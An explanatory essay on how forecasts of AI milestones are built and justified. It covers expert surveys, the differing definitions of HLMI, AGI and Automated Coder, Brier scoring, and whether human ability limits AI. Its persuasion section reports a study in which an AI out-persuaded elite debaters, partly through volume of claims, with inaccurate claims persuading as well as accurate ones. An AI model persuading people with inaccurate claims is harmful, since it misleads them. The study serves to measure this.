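# How probability estimates for future AI capability milestones are constructed and justified

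## What does a probability for an AI milestone say?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually give the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. In a widely quoted example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They combined the answers into a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.

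Such a forecast is about a capability milestone, which is an ability defined precisely enough to date when AI first achieves it. The 2023 survey included narrow milestones, such as folding laundry and coding a payment processing site from scratch. The 2047 figure is for the broadest kind, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

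Both kinds of question are about when something becomes feasible, which may be years before it is widely used. In the survey, a narrow task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, in less than a year, build a system to do it, whether or not any lab would choose to. The HLMI question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." So a machine that drives a truck as well as a person reaches its milestone when somebody could build it, but truck drivers keep their jobs until regulators allow the machine and fleets buy it. The HLMI definition also requires the machines to be cheaper than workers, but a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 is not a forecast of how many people will have lost their jobs by then.

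### The curve behind a median year

The 10% and the 50% are two points on a single curve, which gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each year. This cumulative probability can stay level or rise, but it cannot fall, because anything that arrives by 2030 has also arrived by 2040. It doesn't have to reach 100%, since the milestone may never arrive. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences for *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Of the 164 who finished, 15 gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away, which the researchers counted as "never".

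The median year is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. Headlines report this number, but it doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about a broadly capable AI system that could do 90% of the tasks people do for pay. The median answers were a 10% chance within 15 years, 50% within 32.5 years and 90% within 60. Someone who planned only for the median would overlook a 10% chance that the system arrives in less than half that time and a 10% chance that it takes almost twice as long or longer.

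Median years can also refer to different milestones, even when the milestones share a name. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in that forecasting group's survey for 2025 had a median of 2030 for "HLMI", 17 years earlier than the median for researchers surveyed in 2023. But the group defines HLMI as AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out manual work such as that of electricians and surgeons. The 17-year gap may partly reflect this difference in definition, as well as different participants and a later survey date.

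A curve also fixes how a forecaster should respond when time passes and nothing happens. Take invented numbers. A forecaster gives a milestone 10% within 5 years and 50% within 20. That puts 10 points of probability on the first five years, 40 points on the next fifteen, and the remaining 50 on "later or never". Five years go by without the milestone. The first 10 points are now dead, and the surviving 90 have to be rescaled so that they add up to 100% again. The chance of arrival in the next fifteen years is therefore

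(0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.44.

The forecaster's probability for year 20 has fallen from 50% to 44%, though their view of how hard the problem is hasn't changed. The median has also moved later, to the year when the old curve reached 55%. The survey's figures give the same result. If 2027 ends without HLMI and nothing else changes, the survey's 50% probability by 2047 becomes 44%. Usually, other things do change. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined median for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. A year passing without HLMI would have moved the median later, and by much less.

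### Forecasts with an "if"

The HLMI question asked respondents to assume that scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption", so the 50% by 2047 is conditional on that assumption. An unconditional probability must also include the chance of disruption. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a war, a pandemic or some other disaster bad enough to keep HLMI from arriving by 2047, then using the survey's 50%, their unconditional probability is 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. It is unclear whether a government-ordered halt to AI development would count as a "major negative disruption", and respondents may well have made different assumptions about this.

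Other conditional forecasts link one milestone to what might follow it. In *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) estimated how likely AI progress would be to speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. A forecaster can give a high answer and still think the speed-up very unlikely, because the condition itself may be unlikely. If a forecaster gives the condition 20% and the speed-up 30% given the condition, the chance of both is 6%. If the condition is never met, nobody can check the 30% against an outcome.

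### Degrees of belief, and how to score them

The percentages in AI forecasts are degrees of belief, meaning they express how confident a person is that something will happen. An insurer can estimate the yearly chance of a house fire by counting fires across many houses, but there is no comparable set of cases for estimating the chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives by 2047. A forecaster's percentage can be read as betting odds. Someone who sincerely believes a milestone has a 10% chance would be about equally willing to take either side of a bet at nine to one against it.

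A single probability estimate is almost impossible to refute. If an event given a 20% chance happens, the forecaster can fairly reply that such events happen about one time in five. But many forecasts together can be tested for calibration, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies. About 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen, about 20% of those given 20%, and so on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built a small check of this kind into their survey by adding four near-term questions, including whether highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019 and whether OpenAI would beat a professional human team at the video game Dota 2.

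A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely milestones from unlikely ones. If 50 of 100 milestones arrive on time, a forecaster who gives each one 50% is perfectly calibrated. Forecasters therefore also use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. The forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Suppose a second forecaster gives 80% to fifty of the milestones, of which 40 arrive, and 20% to the other fifty, of which 10 arrive. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but averages 0.16, which is better because the forecasts separate likely milestones from unlikely ones.

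The score also gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Someone who believes 20% and states 20% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Rounding the forecast down to zero would raise it to 0.20, because the forecaster would receive the full penalty of 1 in the one case out of five where the event happens.

Scores for forecasts of distant milestones come in late, and the first ones are not very informative. The forecaster described earlier gave a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive in the first five years. If it hasn't arrived by then, that part of the curve scores 0.01, while a rival's forecast of 2% scores 0.0004. The gap is tiny and rests on a single event, and the 50% for year 20 will go unscored for another fifteen years.

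### Where the numbers come from

Grace and colleagues write of judgments about future AI that "there are no established methods of making them well", and they list half a dozen rough ones, from economic models to comparison with similar past events. Most published probabilities rely on two. The first is expert elicitation, the structured collection of probabilities or dates from people with relevant knowledge, as in the 2023 survey. AI researchers know the technology but, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, may have no particular skill at forecasting. The second is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster measures something that has grown steadily, such as the computing power that goes into AI systems, and extends the growth forward to estimate when it will cross a level that represents the milestone. Because the growth rate and the right level are uncertain, the result is a spread of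 dates, which gives a probability curve. The two methods overlap in practice, since somebody has to judge which level represents the milestone, and experts look at trends before they answer surveys.

### Early forecasts

People made forecasts about thinking machines well before they attached probabilities to those forecasts, and later writers have often read the early forecasts as if they included probabilities.

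The most famous AI milestone includes a percentage that is easy to misread as the probability of reaching it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and must work out which is which. Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" it would be possible to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The 70% sets how well the machine must play (guessing would be right 50% of the time), and Turing gave no figure for his own confidence. He also forecast that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", and either forecast could come true without the other.

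The mathematician I. J. Good came closer to present practice. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of early AI forecasts written for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1959 report in which Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within a century. Good thought it more likely than not that it would. This conditional guess gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989, but Good did not state how probable the range was.

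Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", the line that critics of AI forecasting like best. The prediction is commonly dated to Simon's *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. The memorial page *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001* treats the 1965 book and a volume from the start of the decade as the same work, which probably explains the discrepancy. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines did not have this capability by either date.

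Muehlhauser nonetheless thinks the line sounds more extravagant alone than it does in context. Simon went on to predict that people would keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind. I find no reason for that doubt in Simon's economics.

Simon's argument rested on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it, so people can still have jobs even where machines are better at everything. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's illustration from another 1960 paper. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, firms will employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. In the same paper, Simon expected that the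 "technical capability" to replace people in every function of an organization would exist in "much less than twenty-five years", but remarked that this "says nothing of how we shall use them". He was bold about feasibility and cautious about adoption. His forecast about feasibility failed, but Langlois judged in 2002 that the paper's predictions about the division of work between people and machines had held up remarkably well.

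The first known survey on the subject dates from 1972. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) wrote that an objective basis for predicting the field's progress was "lacking at present", so he reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. (Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the respondents as the audience of a London lecture series, but Michie's text says only that the article is based on the lectures and treats the poll separately.) Muehlhauser reads the results as showing that 27% expected computing systems with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* lists the answers as 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, so the middle group may have meant 50 years rather than an earlier date.

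These percentages are shares of people. The poll apparently did not ask how confident anyone was, so adding the first two does not show that the experts of 1972 saw a 59% chance of human-level machines within 50 years. A respondent who answered "50 years" might have been nearly certain or just guessing. The poll does count against the idea that early experts were uniformly overoptimistic, because almost three quarters of the predictions had still not been shown wrong when Grace (2015) reviewed them in *Michie and overoptimism*. The 50-year mark passed in 2022. To score the middle group, we would have to decide whether any machine that year had intelligence at the adult human level, and the poll's wording offers no test for that.

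## How are milestones defined by what humans can do?

Many later surveys replaced the "adult human level" of Michie's poll with a description of the work a machine must be able to do. Their wordings differ in ways that headlines omit, and a probability applies only to the wording the forecasters were given.

### Why forecasters use human tasks

Forecasters can state battery prices in dollars per kilowatt-hour, but AI capability has no agreed unit. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reports a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom doubted that systems can be ranked by intelligence on a single scale. AI Impacts told respondents to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that progress in AI capabilities was "an imprecise concept" and asked them to use whatever meaning came naturally to them.

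Human tasks partly avoid this problem because respondents already know what the tasks involve. An AI researcher may not know how to score general intelligence but knows roughly what a truck driver does. Müller and Bostrom also wanted to avoid the phrase "human-level intelligence", which they thought provoked resistance. They cite a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that asked when machines would simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" besides learning. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "never". Müller and Bostrom asked about professions instead, and only 7 of their 170 respondents chose "never" when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%. The audiences differed, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

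There is also an economic reason for defining milestones by what humans can do. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a report on the first AI Impacts survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues argued that society would change profoundly once machines could do all tasks more cost-effectively than people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) keeps the comparison with humans but not the economic criterion. It lists tasks that test the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person and does not try to predict automation. Because it leaves out physical skills and specialized know-how, a machine could pass every test on the list and still be unable to do a tax accountant's job.

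### From "most professions" to "every task"

Müller and Bostrom coined the term HLMI for a machine that could "carry out most human professions" at least as well as "a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. The objection has some merit. A typical human cannot perform surgery, so on a literal reading a machine that cannot do so either would meet the standard for that profession. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of the profession.

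They later regretted leaving "most" vague. It could mean most of the professions on a list, or the professions in which most people work. A few occupations, such as shop work and driving, employ many people, so a machine might be able to replace a large share of workers but still be unable to do the work of most professions.

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues kept the name HLMI but made the definition much harder to meet. Unaided machines would have to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with serving on a jury. They pointed out that surveys with easier definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. This is because if reaching milestone A guarantees that milestone B has been reached, B must be at least as likely as A to have been reached by any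 given year.

Surveys have not always produced earlier dates for less demanding milestones. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh surveyed AI and robotics experts using Müller and Bostrom's definition. Grace and colleagues called Walsh's question "almost identical to ours" and took the similar results as a sign that their findings held outside machine learning. In the appendix to their paper, however, they describe Müller and Bostrom's definition as less demanding. The dates in Walsh's survey should therefore have been earlier than theirs, but they were a few years later.

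In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task". This wording defines the typical human and allows some tasks to remain out of reach. The combined median year was 2060, compared with 2058 for the stricter wording of a 2016 survey analyzed in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys were three years apart and had different respondents, but I suspect that many people answer a question about human-level AI in general and pay little attention to the exact threshold.

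Other changes of wording also seem to affect forecasts greatly. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues observe that HLMI, which is defined by tasks, should imply FAOL or come close to it, because occupations are made up of tasks. Yet in the 2023 survey the median year for FAOL was about 70 years later than for HLMI, and the researchers do not know why.

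### Percentages, panels and a company's choice

More recent definitions set numerical thresholds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the spring of 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

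- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The professional's performance is fixed at its 2025 level, so the standard does not rise if people get better at their jobs by using AI. The panel counts AGI as existing only when more than half of the panelists agree that it does, so strictly speaking, panelists are forecasting what their fellow panelists will think. The article's wording is not entirely consistent, since a footnote describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance", which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

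According to LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, people often use terms for advanced AI interchangeably. For this kind of reason, the AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones, such as the Automated Coder (AC), which covers only programming. In the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a company has an AC if its work would go as fast with AI and no human coders as with human coders and no AI, with the AI using up to 5% of the company's computing power. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) restate the idea in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, where a company with an AC would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

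This test combines quality, speed and cost in a single decision. It also compares AI alone with people alone, although engineers who use AI may do better than either. A company could therefore reach the AC milestone and still have good reason to keep all its engineers.

However, no company is likely to face this choice, so nobody can observe what it would choose. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that layoffs are a poor measure because labor laws affect them, and suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. The objection only partly applies, because the milestone depends on what a company would prefer, not on whom it lays off. Spending would be easier to observe, but it also depends on prices and budgets.

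It is also unclear which measurement corresponds to an AC. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that they did not know what time horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Earlier that year, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required time horizon from three years to one after a new model impressed him.

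The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends the test to research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Under an earlier definition, SAR had to match a company's best researchers if there were 30 times as many of them, each working 30 times faster. Forecasts made under the two definitions are not comparable.

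The AI Futures Project defines Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Whether a system meets this definition does not depend on a company's choice. In 2025, the project adopted a more exact definition for modeling, under which the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. This version may be easier to reach than the first definition suggests, because most people in those jobs are not top experts.

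| Milestone | Human standard | Tasks covered | Cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Typical human | Most professions | No limit | Each respondent |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | "Human workers" | Every task | Lower than human | Each respondent |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | "Human workers" | Every occupation | Lower than human | Each respondent |
| Human-level machine intelligence, Zhang and colleagues | Median person paid for the task | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | No limit | Each respondent |
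| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At most 5 times human | Majority of the panel |
| AC, Lifland and colleagues | Company's engineers without AI | Coding | Whatever the company would accept | Company's hypothetical choice |
| SAR, Lifland and colleagues | World's best researchers without AI | AI research | Whatever the company would accept | Company's hypothetical choice |
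| TED-AI, Lifland and colleagues | Top experts | Virtually all tasks; white-collar work in practice | Limit on computing power in the 2025 version | The forecasters |

HLMI and FAOL refer to "machines" in the plural, so thousands of specialized machines could satisfy them even if none had broad abilities, whereas the panel's AGI has to be one system. "Unaided" means the machines get no human help, but the AI Impacts wording does not specify whether the workers they are compared with may use machines.

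### One system, eight definitions

A system that beats most professionals at 85% of desk tasks, but costs twice as much as they do and can do no physical work, would fall well short of Grace and colleagues' HLMI. It would also fail to meet FAOL. In both cases, the reasons are that it can't do all desk tasks or any physical ones, and that it costs more than human workers. Zhang and colleagues set no cost limit, but the system would still miss their threshold of 90% of all economically relevant tasks.

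The system comes closer to the panel's AGI, because its lack of physical skills doesn't matter and its cost is well within the limit. But 85% is below the required 90%, and a system that beats most professionals may beat only 51 in every 100. The system is further from TED-AI, which would require it to surpass top experts at nearly everything.

Whether the system counts as AC depends on whether coding is among the tasks it does well. If it is, a company might pay double, especially for faster work. SAR is less likely, because the system would have to replace the best researchers in the world. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI is the hardest to judge. Cost is irrelevant and the human standard is low, but it is unclear whether a machine that does 85% of an accountant's tasks can "carry out" accountancy, and whether enough professions consist of desk work to count as "most".

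Now suppose the developer improves the system until it beats a 90th-percentile professional at 91% of the tasks in every desk occupation, and puts it on sale. The system now meets the panel's conditions for AGI but still falls well short of HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it.

### Single named tasks

The AI Impacts surveys also include specific tasks, 39 of them in 2023. In one, the AI receives a set of specifications and must build an entire payment site, including secure payment integration, "without more input from humans". In another, it must produce a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift.

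Each task can have its own human standard. A laundry-folding machine must be as good and as fast as the median clothing store employee. A translation system need only match someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. Phone banking software must do the job without annoying customers more than human operators do.

Some wordings also limit how the AI may succeed. To reach the Go milestone, a program must defeat the best players after training on only as many games as those players have played. According to the questionnaire, AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. AI had already won at Go, so the milestone measures how efficiently it learns.

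Tasks like these are easier to judge than HLMI because someone can run a test. The surveys ask whether a task is feasible, so a successful demonstration is enough to show that a milestone has been met. Without one, the milestone may still have been met, because a lab may be able to build a system that it has not built. Some criteria are also unclear. The song question does not specify how many listeners must be fooled, or whether one success in a thousand attempts would be enough. The mathematics question is stricter about reliability, since the AI must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for top journals. It must also come up with the theorems.

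Because each task is defined so precisely, achieving it is weak evidence of general ability. A company could build a system whose songs Taylor Swift fans can't tell from hers but that can't help anyone wire a house. Some task definitions are meant to limit such specialization. The one for assembling LEGO sets, for example, requires "non-specialized robotics hardware." But a forecaster who knew when AI would achieve each of the 39 tasks would still have to judge how much of human work they represent.

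### The hardest task sets the date

A milestone that covers every task is reached only when AI can do all of them. The probability of reaching it by a given year therefore can't be higher than the probability that AI can do the least likely task by then, and it may be far lower.

Suppose there are 100 tasks and each has a 95% chance of being feasible by 2050. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all 100 are feasible is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the chance that at least 90 are feasible is about 99%. If a single advance would make all of them feasible, both figures are 95%. So a forecaster's probability for "every task" depends heavily on whether they expect the tasks to become feasible together, and the surveys include no direct question about this.

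Respondents may not think about the hardest task unless something prompts them to. In the 2016 survey, people who had studied in North America gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 74 years, but put the automation of AI researchers about 124 years away. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. Both pairs are inconsistent if AI research counts as a task, because HLMI can't arrive before machines can do AI research. In the FAOL questions, AI Impacts did prompt respondents, by first asking them to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable and to estimate when that would happen.

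The last tasks to be automated can matter a great deal economically, which is a reason to let a single hard task decide a milestone's date. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models production as a combination of tasks, ordered by how much computation they need. People can do all of the tasks, but machines can do only those below a threshold. The tasks are generally treated as complements, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

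A simplified version shows the effect. Let machines do half the tasks and people the other half, and let total output be

Y = 1 / (0.5/m + 0.5/h),

where m is the machines' output and h is the people's. If both are 1, total output is 1. If the machines become a hundred times as productive and the people's output stays the same, the total rises only to about 1.98, and no further improvement in the machines can take it past 2. Workers could move into the remaining tasks and raise that ceiling, but the tasks that machines can't do would still hold back the economy. A forecaster interested in economic transformation therefore has some reason to care about the last few tasks.

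### Is there a human level to reach?

AI's strengths and weaknesses do not match those of people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* gives the example of a sum that takes a computer one elementary operation but probably takes the brain the equivalent of billions. On this view, "human level" is a poor name for a single point in time, because AI passes people at different tasks in different decades. Similarly, the survey respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems.

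A definition that covers every task gives a definite date, but by that date machines would be far better than people at most things. It also sets a standard that no person meets, because nobody can do every job. *A Definition of AGI* rejects a standard built from the combined skills of all educated people, calling it "superhuman".

The usual answer to this objection is to use task lists and percentages. A list shows which abilities are present and which are missing, and a threshold such as 90% lets a milestone count as reached despite a few gaps. I think this works well enough for forecasting, where the aim is a date that people can agree on, but the percentage depends on how one counts. If a machine can do 18 of a job's 20 tasks, it can do 90% of the tasks, but only 50% of the work if the other two take up half the working week.

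The panel's definition also has the hardest-task problem. It allows AI to fail a tenth of the tasks within each occupation but exempts no occupation, so a single desk job in which AI could do only 85% of the tasks would delay the AGI milestone. In practice, the panelists might well vote that AGI had arrived anyway.

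## Is human ability an upper limit for AI?

All eight definitions in the table above measure AI against people. The meaning of a date for human-level AI depends on whether AI keeps improving afterwards, so forecasters need a view on whether human ability is a limit.

People who believe human ability is an upper limit for AI can mean different things. The strongest version is that AI can't exceed people at anything, in which case HLMI, as Grace and colleagues define it, would have a probability of zero in every year. This version is false because pocket calculators already exceed people at arithmetic, but that doesn't rule out a narrower version about systems that learn from human writing.

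Others expect AI to overtake people eventually but to slow down as it nears their level. Suppose an AI system scores 60 on a test and gains 10 points a year. If the trend continues, the system will reach the best human score, 90, in three years and 100 in four. If the pace halves above 80 points, it will reach 90 in four years and 100 in six. The slowdown delays the human-level milestone by one year and the superhuman one by two. If progress slows in this way, a forecaster who simply extends the trend will make a larger mistake the further a milestone lies beyond human ability.

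The most modest version of the claim is that AI may never do much better than a trained person on some tasks, however capable it becomes at others. Calling coin tosses is the extreme case, since a child and a machine would both be right half the time. If a milestone literally requires AI to be better than people at every task, it could never be reached if even one task like this were included.

### Learning from human text

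Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word in text that people have written. This seems to imply that a model that imitated people perfectly would be as good as people and no better.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A chemist can report a compound's melting point by reading a thermometer, but a model predicting that number has to recall it or work it out from the compound's structure. The same model also has to predict what lawyers, poets and chess commentators write, although no single author of the training text needed to know all those trades. Training therefore rewards abilities beyond those of humans, but this doesn't show that a model will acquire them.

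A chess experiment gives more direct evidence. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a language model on game records, and the model sometimes outperformed every player whose games it had learned from. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output almost every time. Suppose 60% of players find the best move in a position and 40% make various mistakes. A model that imitates the players faithfully will also make a mistake 40% of the time. At a low temperature, it will nearly always play the most common move, which here is the best one, as if the players had taken a vote.

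The vote only corrects mistakes that differ from player to player. If most players make the same mistake, the model will make it too. Voting could therefore make a model somewhat better than the people it imitates, but probably not much better.

Reinforcement learning makes AI less dependent on human examples. The system tries something, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher next time. AlphaGo, for example, learned from games it played against itself, which were data that no human had produced. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton predict that AI will go beyond human knowledge by learning mostly from the results of its own actions. This is a good answer to the argument that AI cannot surpass humans by imitating them when a computer can supply the score, as in a board game, but many kinds of work have no such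 score.

It can also be hard to tell imitation from originality. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses to a large set of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. One mathematician, Roman Sauer, recognized a favorite trick from his own work in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick came from human papers, but no human had used it to solve those problems. Sauer was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative".

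### Persuasion

Skill cannot reduce the part of error that is due to chance, which statisticians call irreducible error. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that this error is large in several areas where people hope for or fear superhuman AI, and that trained people are already close to the limit it sets. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

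In the largest test of persuasion so far, AI was more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

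The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid preparation. The researchers later gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
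|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI clearly beat the debaters, and none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. If trained people had been close to the limit, the AI should have roughly tied with the debaters.

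The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how much opinions changed. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

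So in short messages at human speed, the AI was no more persuasive than the best-prepared people. Both may have reached the limit of how persuasive 50 words can be. But people type slowly, and a persuader doesn't need to type at that speed.

The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. On average, those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

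This result doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. Many people give to children's charities without being persuaded, and participants could lose at most £1. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, which kept debaters from using prepared text, a simple aid that would have reduced the AI's speed advantage. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, treats the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be, but that judgment is premature for persuasion.

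The limit on lasting persuasion may be lower than the limit on immediate persuasion, for both humans and AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. All the conversations were in text and between strangers, so the results may not carry over to a courtroom or to advice from a friend.

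### Forecasting world events

Forecasting is a better candidate for a human limit, because chance plays such an obvious part in it. The Brier score shows how large that part can be. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, an event has a 90% chance of happening. A forecaster who states 90% has an expected score of

0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09,

and nobody can expect to do better. A forecaster who states 80% has an expected score of 0.10. Chance accounts for 0.09 of that and the forecaster's mistake for only 0.01. Real differences in skill therefore produce small differences in score, and it takes many questions to detect them.

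The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and a computer generates the rest from data series such as share prices. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points, about one year of AI progress at the time. The institute extrapolated that the best models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

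AI reached the level of superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that in April superforecasters still led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on the market questions, which often call for judgment about one-off events. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on those questions too. There is no sign that progress slowed as AI approached the human level.

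"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker finding than it sounds, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The human forecasts also date from 2024, and the institute compares them with newer AI forecasts by adjusting for question difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts are not updated. The company has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

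Live contests avoid this problem because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out luck, though four of them outscored every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points per question.

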